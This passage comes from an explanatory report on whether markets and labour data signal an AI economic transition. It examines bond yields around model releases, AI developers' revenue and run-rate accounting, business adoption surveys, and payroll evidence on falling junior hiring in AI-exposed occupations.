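| 17 with earlier forecasts | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |

For the 13 releases after which forecasts moved later, no figure is below 0.74. The test with shifted yields has to leave out releases after early July 2025, so it has less data. The result also holds when Andrews and Farboodi drop any single release or control for economic news, though it loses statistical significance if they remove certain pairs of releases. The evidence for an effect is fairly good within the shorter window but doubtful over the longer one, partly because 16 of the 30 releases came in 2025 and their windows overlap heavily.

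The fall in yields is puzzling. According to the consumption argument, if a model brings general AI closer, investors should expect to become rich or die sooner, and yields should rise. In the simplest version of the theory, a fall means the reverse. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall, the average release would have had to lower expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to nearly 1.5 points of growth or 3 points of yearly probability. It is hard to believe that three years of better AI made investors that much more pessimistic about growth or that much more confident that nothing extreme would happen.

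A lower chance of extinction or limitless abundance can't be the whole explanation. Either outcome would make all bonds worthless, so a change in its probability should affect the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds in the same proportion, but long-term ordinary bonds rose more than inflation-linked ones. In the same simplified model, greater uncertainty doesn't explain much either.

Andrews and Farboodi consider several other explanations. In Maresca's, the people who hold bonds lose out. Another is that the gains go to wealthy households, which save a larger share of their income and put some of those savings into safe bonds. A third is that faster growth might bring the government more tax revenue and make its debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US government default didn't move much around the releases, which counts against this third explanation.

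The investment firm PIMCO finds some of these mechanisms plausible. Its *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* suggests that AI may lower real rates in the medium term by increasing saving and improving public finances, even if it raises growth later.

None of these explanations explains why yields fell after releases that moved forecasts earlier but did not rise after releases that moved them later. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that even the disappointing releases contained some good news. Metaculus forecasters raised their probability of human-level AI before 2040 by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

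Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take seriously the possibility that AI will transform the economy. The evidence supports the weaker claim that investors think AI matters for more than the profits of AI companies. Yields could fall because investors expect slightly lower inflation or a slightly smaller budget deficit, and neither requires AI to do most human work.

### Open and closed models

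Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added many more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. His sample has 23 open releases and 24 closed ones, from late 2022 to 2025. The 30-year yield fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points in the 15 trading days on either side of a closed release, and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around an open one. When he combined the two kinds, the effect was close to zero.

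This makes the original finding harder to interpret as a judgement about AI progress, because open and closed models use much the same technology. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead a wider range of firms to borrow and invest, whereas large technology companies could fund much of their investment themselves. Investors may also expect open and closed models to benefit different people. He found no clear difference between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts earlier and those that moved them later, or between models near the frontier and models well behind it.

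The rise around open releases is the less certain part of the result, since in some of his tests it is hard to distinguish from the general trend. Andrews and Farboodi report that their own results change little when they add Meta and DeepSeek, both of which released open models. There are too few releases to draw strong conclusions from the contrast.

### Where real rates stand, and what else moves them

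Real interest rates have risen since 2020, but the timing doesn't fit AI very well. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studies the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Most estimates of this rate for the United States have risen by about one percentage point. The paper's daily changes imply that the yield on 10-year inflation-linked bonds rose by about 1.6 points between January 2020 and September 2025.

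In the earlier table, a 2% yearly chance of explosive growth would produce roughly this increase. But the natural rate rose mostly between 2021 and 2023, and few investors outside technology were thinking about AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In three-day windows around that date and 25 later AI release dates, four estimates of the natural rate each fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. AI may still have pushed rates up on other days, because investors also learn about it from company results, rumours and their own use of it.

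Government borrowing could also explain the rise, because a government that borrows more has to offer higher interest to attract lenders. Official projections of US federal debt ten years ahead rose by about 20% of GDP over the period. Yet Christensen and Rudebusch find that 52 pieces of news about taxes, spending and elections account for only about a fifth of the rise in the natural rate, and they think even that may be an overestimate. Rates fell slightly around Federal Reserve meetings, so most of the increase remains unexplained. Because natural rates seem to have risen in many countries, Christensen and Rudebusch suspect global causes, such as political tensions that make it harder for savings to move across borders.

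Borrowing for data centres could raise rates too. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has argued that heavy investment in AI increases the demand for capital and that households may save less if they expect higher wages. He modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate of interest because of higher productivity. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will hold inflation down, which would allow the Fed to keep interest rates lower. If real rates rise in 2027 because technology companies are borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars, the rise will be evidence of a building boom but only indirect evidence of what bond investors expect AI to achieve.

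The people building AI seem to expect much faster growth than bond investors do. In an interview recorded in March 2026, Basil Halperin, one of the economists who first made the interest-rate argument, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

### Why share prices are harder to read

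A bond pays a fixed amount, so its price depends mainly on how much people value future money. The price of a share also depends on the company's future profits, which a transition could raise or lower. A company that builds very powerful AI might earn enormous profits, or it might lose them to competitors, or the government might take it over. If AI kills everyone, the company's shares will be worth nothing. A rising share price could therefore mean that investors expect more from AI or that they have become less afraid of it.

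The company that benefits from AI may not be listed on the stock market. Chow and colleagues gave OpenAI as an example in 2023. Good prospects for AI also do not always help its suppliers. For example, DeepSeek's cheap model caused Nvidia's shares to fall 17% in a day.

Even an average of all shares is ambiguous, because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate that investors use to discount them. If we ignore risk and assume that dividends grow at the same rate as consumption, the price of a share is its yearly dividend divided by $r-g$. With impatience of 1% and $\sigma=0.5$, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 3%, and shares cost 50 times their dividend. If expected growth rises to 3%, the interest rate becomes 7% and shares cost only 25 times their dividend. With $\sigma=1$, the two effects cancel. Estimates of $\sigma$ vary widely, and Chow and colleagues cite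 one as low as 0.1. At that value, share prices would fall sharply on news of faster growth.

Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in Nvidia's share price around the 30 model releases. Shareholders may still have reacted to the news, since opposite effects could have cancelled out.

A better sign might be a widening gap between companies whose products become more valuable alongside AI and companies whose products AI could replace. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* proposed looking for such a gap and said asset prices looked normal in 2023. But the gap would also widen if AI merely replaced some office software, so it would suggest a transition only if it spread well beyond the technology industry.

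## What do AI revenue and business adoption show?

AI revenue shows that customers find today's systems useful, which spending on data centres can't show. But the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is still only about 0.1% of world output, and surveys suggest that AI is spreading to new firms much more slowly than revenue is growing. Neither revenue nor adoption would necessarily rise if a crunch began inside a developer's own research department.

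Customers who pay for AI today already have work for it, whereas companies that build data centres are betting on what it will do in a few years. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power with customers who can leave at any time. (An S-1 is the prospectus that an American company files before it sells shares to the public.) Customers' freedom to leave is a risk for shareholders, but it makes revenue better evidence about AI, because they probably stay only if the product works.

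Revenue could still mislead if investors were covering most of the cost of serving customers. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That loss includes research spending, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI sells its products below cost. Anthropic's accounts are clearer on this point. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, about 15% of its $16.3 billion revenue, down from 88% a year earlier.

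Existing customers are also buying much more. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year ago now spend roughly nine times as much. But Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether they use Claude themselves or resell it inside products that their own investors subsidise. Much of the growth has come from using AI to write software, so the revenue is weaker evidence that AI can do other kinds of work.

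### Run rates

Most published figures are run rates, which scale recent sales up to a year. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews account, based on an unnamed source, of how Anthropic calculates its own:

$$\text{run rate}=13\times\text{usage sales in the last 28 days}+12\times\text{monthly subscriptions}$$

As a hypothetical example, usage sales of $5 billion over 28 days and monthly subscriptions of $0.5 billion would give an annual run rate of $71 billion. If one customer spent an additional $400 million on a single project during those 28 days, the run rate would rise by $5.2 billion, even if that customer never bought anything again.

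In the table, Anthropic's February and May figures come from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and its prospectus figures come from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI's latest figure comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and most of the remaining figures come from Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026).

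| Date | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6 billion (company) | – |
| Start of 2026 | $20 billion (company) | – |
| February 2026 | – | $14 billion (company) |
| May 2026 | – | $47 billion (company) |
| July 2026 | – | $65 billion (unnamed sources) |
| End of September 2026 | almost $50 billion (unnamed source) | $71 billion (prospectus) |
| End of October 2026 | – | $81 billion (prospectus) |
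| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion (no source given) | – |

Anthropic's prospectus lists actual revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

A fast-growing company's run rate can be far above its revenue over the past year. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the 12 months to September 2026 at $35 billion, half its run rate at the end of that month. Growth explains most of the gap, since four times its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion is $68 billion, close to the run rate.

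AI revenue growth has slowed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% in the third quarter, after rising by more than 140% in the second. OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50%, but its revenue run rate then stayed flat for two months.

### Gross sales, net sales and double counting

On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue run rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the reported figure was $50 billion. Investors had tried to put OpenAI's figures on the same basis as Anthropic's, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*.

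Anthropic and OpenAI treat sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon, Amazon bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic counts the full $100, which is gross reporting, while net reporting would deduct the fee. OpenAI leaves sales through cloud partners out of its run rate. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that investors applied the 70% growth OpenAI had told them about to an adjusted August estimate of $40 billion, which gives $68 billion. Shares in AI companies fell when the lower figure came out, although customers had not reduced their spending.

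Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud providers in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Without those sales, its run rate at the end of September would have been about $37 billion, well below OpenAI's. With cloud sales included for both, the two companies were about level, so which one appears to lead depends heavily on how those sales are counted.

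The size of the fee is also uncertain. A Reuters analysis cited by Business Standard put it at about 16% of each dollar earned through cloud partners. But Anthropic's fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about a third of what it earned through cloud providers. If the same proportion still applies, deducting the fees would lower October's $81 billion to about $68 billion.

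Adding up the revenue of AI developers and cloud companies counts some money twice. Anthropic spent about 55 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If it bought all of that computing from Amazon, a $100 sale would appear as $100 at Anthropic and $55 at Amazon, plus Amazon's fee, though the customer paid only $100. Investors' money can also come back to them as cloud revenue. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Outside customers' spending on AI is therefore better evidence of its usefulness than cloud companies' AI revenue.

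### Forecasting from revenue

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses revenue as one anchor for its forecasts. Its rule of thumb is that revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale of benchmark scores:

$$R_{\text{later}}=R_{\text{now}}\times 10^{\Delta/15}$$

Here $R$ is yearly revenue and $\Delta$ is the number of points gained. The index has been rising by 14 points a year, which implies that revenue grows 8.6-fold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $131 billion in late October 2026, if we ignore the differences in their accounting. The last column of the table compares the projection with world output of $118 trillion in 2025, a World Bank figure quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

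| October of | Points gained | Projected yearly revenue | Share of 2025 world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0 | $0.13 trillion | 0.1% |
| 2027 | 14 | $1.1 trillion | 1% |
| 2028 | 28 | $9.6 trillion | 8% |
| 2029 | 42 | $83 trillion | 70% |

The rule has worked fairly well in 2026. Combined run rates rose from about $34 billion early in the year to $131 billion roughly nine months later, a 3.9-fold increase where the rule predicted fivefold. But small changes in the growth rate change the forecast a lot. In October, Anthropic added $10 billion and OpenAI seems to have added almost nothing. If the total kept growing at that month's percentage rate, it would reach about $0.9 trillion in two years, less than a tenth of what the rule predicts.

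The size of the market limits how far revenue can grow. On this projection, by about the start of 2030 two companies would be earning as much as the whole world produced in 2025. An AI transition could make the world economy much larger and allow for more revenue, but a forecaster who relies on that has already assumed the transition. Anthropic's prospectus cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI's total economic impact through 2031 will be $22.5 trillion, though Anthropic thinks this figure is probably too low. The two companies' revenue alone would pass it by the middle of 2029.

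Supply would become a problem even sooner. Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, revenue of $9.6 trillion would require about $4.6 trillion of computing a year, more than four times what the five largest technology companies are expected to invest in 2027. Developers could avoid this limit by earning more from each chip. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08, but the figures in its amended prospectus imply a fall to about $1.70 in the third quarter.

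Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply, and it has to buy capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. OpenAI's record also suggests that supply affects revenue. Its annualised revenue was about $10 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity at the end of 2024 and again at the end of 2025. While the shortage lasts, revenue partly reflects how many chips a developer could order more than a year earlier, so it is not fully independent of the figures on chip sales and data centres.

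### When prices fall

Revenue is price multiplied by use, and the price of any given capability has been falling quickly. If it kept falling at the 3.2-fold yearly rate that *Efficiency vs Capability* reports for open models, after two years customers could use the same capability about ten times as much for the same total cost. Revenue grows only if use rises faster than prices fall, or if customers switch to better, more expensive models.

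This makes OpenAI's flat revenue run rate in the autumn hard to interpret. The company has cut prices aggressively, and in October it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models. If the average price its customers pay had halved since September, an unchanged run rate would mean use had doubled. OpenAI doesn't publish that average. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, so much of its use also brings in no subscription revenue.

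Developers usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Soto and colleagues warn that prices per token are misleading because a more capable model may charge more for each token but need fewer of them. A reasoning model, by contrast, uses more tokens when it writes pages of working before it answers. The price of a finished task is what matters to a customer, and there is disagreement about whether that price is still falling.

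Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5, released in September, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. These are the company's own figures, but it also says it kept its profit margins, so the lower prices don't seem to be a temporary subsidy.

The counterargument is that as models improve, customers give them longer and harder jobs, which use many more tokens. A given task can therefore get cheaper while the average job gets more expensive. Longer and harder jobs may partly explain why OpenAI's researchers used so much more AI in October than in September. An AI transition requires the hardest jobs to become possible for AI, and then cheap enough for it to compete with the people who do them now.

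### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. Until November 2025, it asked only about using AI to produce goods and services. It then began asking about use in any business function, and the share answering yes rose from about 10% to about 18%. Firms hadn't changed what they were doing, so joining the two series would wrongly show adoption nearly doubling almost at once.

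On the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). This real increase of 4 percentage points was half as large as the apparent increase caused by the new wording. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose more than fourfold between February and July 2026. Anthropic sells worldwide and the survey covers only the United States, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that most of the extra revenue came from firms that were already using AI.

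The survey doesn't measure how deeply firms use AI. A firm where one employee asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts the same as a firm where AI agents write most of the software. Soto and colleagues note that other surveys find use is shallow even where many firms report it. They also note that adoption is generally higher among larger firms. The share of people who work for an adopting firm is therefore probably well above 22%. The survey is useful evidence of how far AI has spread, but adoption could reach 100% long before AI did most of the work.

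McKinsey, a consultancy, asks more directly how deeply firms use AI. Its *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Perhaps the agents don't yet save much money, or firms are still paying to reorganise around them. Competition could also hide the benefit, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs, prices may fall and profits may not change. The flat share is therefore only moderate evidence that AI isn't doing much useful work. It also doesn't measure the size of the effect, which may have grown at the firms that already reported one.

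### Systems that a developer keeps for itself

A model that a developer uses only for its own research earns no revenue, however capable it is. Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that, of the $8.95 billion the company spent on computing in the first half of 2026, at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and its own use of Claude, and at most 27% went on serving customers. Anthropic runs all this work on one shared pool of chips and doesn't disclose how it divides them.

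Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, so it gives up sales whenever it uses chips for research. If it moved a tenth of all its computing from customers to research, the customers' share would fall from 27% to 17%. If revenue fell in proportion, the company would lose about 37% of it, or $30 billion a year at October's run rate, a loss that outsiders would notice.

People tracking revenue might not notice if an AI developer used its new chips for research. Anthropic's computing bill almost quadrupled in a year. A company growing that fast could use all its new capacity for research and keep serving customers with its existing chips, so its revenue would stop growing rather than fall. Falling prices, a stronger competitor or weaker demand would have the same effect.

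Developers may have a strong reason to make that choice. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Selling less for a year could be good business if better research tools now would lead to a much better product later. Revenue could then stay flat while AI progressed very fast, the opposite of what the AI Futures Project's rule predicts.

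Computing costs that rise while revenue stagnates would be a slightly better clue. Anthropic's third quarter looked a little like this, with revenue up 47% and spending on computing up roughly 75%. The company gives an ordinary explanation, that new hardware can arrive before the revenue it will support. Anthropic's shares are now public, so investors will be able to make this comparison every quarter, but OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027.

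## Would job losses or slower hiring give early warning?

If AI began to replace people across the economy, employers would probably hire fewer beginners before they laid many people off. American payroll records suggest that this has already happened in the occupations most exposed to AI, but economists disagree about how much of it AI caused. The drop in hiring is also weak evidence that a transition is near, because tools that handle only routine office tasks could also cause it. Total employment would fall much later, and monthly surveys would probably miss the first losses.

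### How AI reaches jobs

An employer whose staff get more done with AI can leave vacancies unfilled, lay people off or hold down pay. Leaving vacancies unfilled is easiest, because the employer can start hiring again if the AI is less useful than expected. This mostly hurts people looking for a first job. Layoffs cost more and are harder to reverse, so they would usually come later. Pay tends to change slowly. It may rise if AI takes over the simple parts of a job, because the remaining work needs more expertise, or fall if AI takes over the expert parts, because more people can then do the job.

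AI can also create work through new products, new tasks and lower prices that attract more customers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) explains why payroll statistics record these jobs late. An established software company can use AI to answer customers' questions as soon as the answers are good enough, but an entrepreneur who writes a program with AI still has to test it and find customers before hiring anyone.

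Job losses at established firms can be a misleading early sign because they leave out hiring by new firms. In the computer era, from 1982 to 1998, existing American firms lost an average of almost a million jobs a year, but new firms added 2.78 million, so total employment grew by about 1.8 million a year.

### What payroll records show

The best-known evidence on AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from the payroll provider ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work AI could do or speed up.

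Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore

$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 19\%$$

below where it would have been if it had kept pace. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper gave headline figures of 13% and 16%, but those came from a different method, so they don't form a series with the 19%.

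The 19% is a gap between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs that AI destroyed. A graduate who becomes a care worker instead of a programmer is still employed, but widens the gap by lowering employment in the more exposed occupations and raising it in the less exposed ones. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, while employment in every older group grew. Across all ages, employment rose by 4% in the most exposed occupations, compared with 6% in the whole sample.

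The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more young people lost their jobs. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found the same in résumés and job advertisements. They identified American firms that were advertising for people to integrate generative AI into their work, according to a summary in *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026). Junior employment fell at these firms because hiring slowed, rather than because of departures or promotions. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California that job losses are higher among college-educated workers in exposed occupations.

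The evidence on pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed occupations, but their data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Lambert and Schindler cite a separate study of résumés and job advertisements, which found that starting pay for junior positions fell by 6.3% at exposed firms. Pay is unlikely to be the earliest sign, since employers rarely cut it.

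### How economists measure exposure

Most of these studies can't observe which firms use AI, so they rely on estimates of which occupations it could affect. The main measure comes from a 2024 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, which used a language model to estimate which tasks in each occupation people could do in half the time or less with generative AI. An occupation's exposure depends on its share of such tasks. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that high exposure doesn't have to mean fewer jobs, because customers may buy much more of something once AI makes it cheaper.

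The Anthropic Economic Index measures use instead. It estimates how many requests to Claude relate to each occupation's tasks, and distinguishes between people handing Claude a task and using its help to do the task themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over. An increase of one standard deviation in this kind of use was associated with a fall in employment of about 10% for workers aged 22 to 25, but less than 2% for those over 30. Where Claude mainly helps, employment was flat for young workers and slightly higher for those over 40. This is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, although it covers only one company's customers.

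The main result doesn't seem to depend much on which measure of AI exposure is used. With five other measures, young workers' employment in the most exposed group still fell by 10% to 13%. A bigger problem is that all of these measures also pick out office jobs held by graduates. College graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed group. Lambert and Schindler find a rank correlation of 0.77 between exposure to AI and suitability for remote work (1 would mean identical rankings). Anything else that hurt young office workers after 2022 could therefore look like an effect of AI.

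Exposure measures also go out of date. The economist Jed Kolko, quoted by Good Morning America, calls the research so far "collectively inconclusive" and notes that the jobs at risk will change as the technology does. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) addresses this problem with an index that researchers can re-estimate, again using language models to do the rating. An outdated measure could hide a transition. If AI spread into occupations that the 2024 ratings treat as safe, hiring would fall there too, and the gap between those occupations and the exposed ones would narrow even as the effect on jobs grew.

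### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several such explanations by comparing occupations that differ in AI exposure but are otherwise similar.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much less young workers' employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The two columns use firms in ADP's records since 2018 and since 2021. Standard errors are in brackets, and researchers usually want an estimate to be at least twice its standard error.

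| Allowing for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which also kept widening after rates had peaked. But the test could miss an effect on software companies that depended on low rates, because it estimates each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates from changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods.

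Over-hiring can explain the early part of the fall, but not the most recent part. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. By November 2022 they had lost only what they gained in the boom. A return to normal should have ended there, but the fall continued. Excluding computer occupations hardly changes the result, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly.

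Education is a much more serious problem for the AI explanation. Allowing for it halves the estimate in one sample and cuts it by more than two thirds in the other. Perhaps disrupted schooling during the pandemic left young graduates less prepared, which would have hurt exposed occupations even without AI. But AI may be best at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without education as the two ends of a range. They also find that exposed jobs lost young workers in occupations with few graduates, so education can't fully explain the losses.

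### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler argue that economists have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder when people work from home. A firm that has moved to remote work may therefore prefer to hire someone experienced.

The data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Considered separately, AI and remote work each seemed to explain the decline in the junior share of new hires equally well. A difference of two standard deviations in either one went with a fall of about five percentage points in that share by 2025. In a calculation that included both, the effect of remote work stayed about the same and the effect of AI mostly disappeared. The remote-work estimate means that, relative to carpenters, about one in 20 new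 hires among financial analysts switched from junior to senior.

Lambert and Schindler also found that junior hiring later fell more in firms and regions that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022. They had no equally good measure of which employers had adopted AI. The management professor Peter Cappelli told Fortune (2026) that the paper's measures of remote work are "very indirect" and that its measures of AI use are weaker still. If AI exposure is a poor guide to AI use, the calculation could attribute to remote work some of the decline that AI caused. Lambert and Schindler simulated such errors and found that the errors would have to be implausibly large to produce the result.

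When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same measure of remote work on ADP's records, most of the AI gap remained, as the table shows. The gap also appeared in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hiring. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls and identify juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler use mostly LinkedIn profiles and identify juniors by job title and work history. Neither source covers all workers, and nobody has yet shown which represents them better.

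The timing of the fall in junior hiring is evidence against AI as its original cause. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release. Lambert and Schindler find the break in their data in late 2022, which is closer to the release but still too soon for AI to have changed many firms' hiring. Employ America notes that only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023.

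AI could still have contributed to the decline later, even though the decline started early. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming suggests that remote work split junior jobs into routine pieces that a machine could then take over. If so, remote work may explain why the decline began, and AI may help explain why it continued after the shift to remote work had largely finished.

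### Why national surveys show so little

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was 13.2 percentage points in ADP's records but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. The survey's 95% range runs from a 5.5-point gap to a 1.1-point gap in the opposite direction. Within professional, information and financial services, however, the two sources agree closely, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. The fall in those industries is therefore probably real, but ADP's figure is a poor estimate for the whole economy.

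The Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution looked for a broader disturbance by comparing how quickly the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with how quickly it changed when computers and the internet arrived. *Money* reports that the pace was similar, and that the changes were already well under way in 2021. The results stop in the summer of 2025. They cover workers of all ages, so a problem confined to people in their early twenties would barely affect them.

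The most recent test is *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026). Fairlie and Wu reasoned that the class of 2026 might be the first to look for work after AI had become common in offices. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The study put their unemployment rate for those months at 7.3%, according to the Greek news site Reporter. Summer averages since 2022 had ranged from 6.3% to 7.8%, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect on hiring*.

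Unemployment among young graduates didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, the rate was almost two percentage points higher but still showed no significant increase. They did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations suited to remote work.

Jacobs, in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US employment*, reports that the unemployment rate for graduates aged 20 to 24 rose from 4.4% in April 2025 to 9.3% in August. Part of that rise is seasonal, because young graduates' unemployment is normally almost two percentage points higher in summer. This is why the comparison with earlier summers matters.

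The two results can both be true. ADP's records show which occupations young people work in, while the unemployment rate shows only whether they have found any job. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a New York Fed estimate that 42% of recent graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, which usually means having a job that doesn't require a degree. That rate was high long before generative AI, so only a change in it would be informative.

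### How large a loss would the surveys notice?

Suppose that AI removed 1% of the jobs in occupations that employ a tenth of all workers. Total employment would fall by

$$0.01\times 0.10=0.001=0.1\%.$$

About 160 million people work in the United States, so a loss of 0.1% of jobs would be roughly 160,000 jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the monthly change in employment from a survey of employers, with a margin of error of a little over 100,000 jobs at 90% confidence. The margin for its household survey is about 600,000. If all the losses came in one month, the employer survey might just detect them, but the household survey would not. If they were spread over a year, the monthly loss would be about 13,000 jobs, far too small to distinguish from chance in either survey.

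A loss would show up in the household survey within a single month only if AI removed almost 4% of the jobs in the exposed occupations that month. Economists would still have to show that AI was responsible, and the government might later revise the figures they used.

By the same arithmetic, employment can fall sharply among young workers while the national total still looks healthy. In ADP's sample, the two most exposed groups employed about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. Losing 11% of those jobs cut the age group's employment by about 6%. The age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the loss was under 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. Across the whole economy, that would be at most about 23,000 jobs a month over 43 months, and growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss.

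The effect is proportionally larger among young people in exposed occupations than in the whole workforce, but a survey includes far fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the Current Population Survey very noisy for such small groups. Payroll companies avoid this problem because they have records on millions of workers, but their customers aren't typical employers. ADP's sample has few firms with under ten employees, so it could miss young people who find work at small new companies.

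### Would the effect come early or late?

Employment effects may come late because using AI for one task is much easier than reorganising a firm around it. Soto and colleagues point out that replacing a whole workflow requires reliable links to a firm's own systems, and these links are often expensive to build. Similarly, factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production methods to benefit fully from electric motors.

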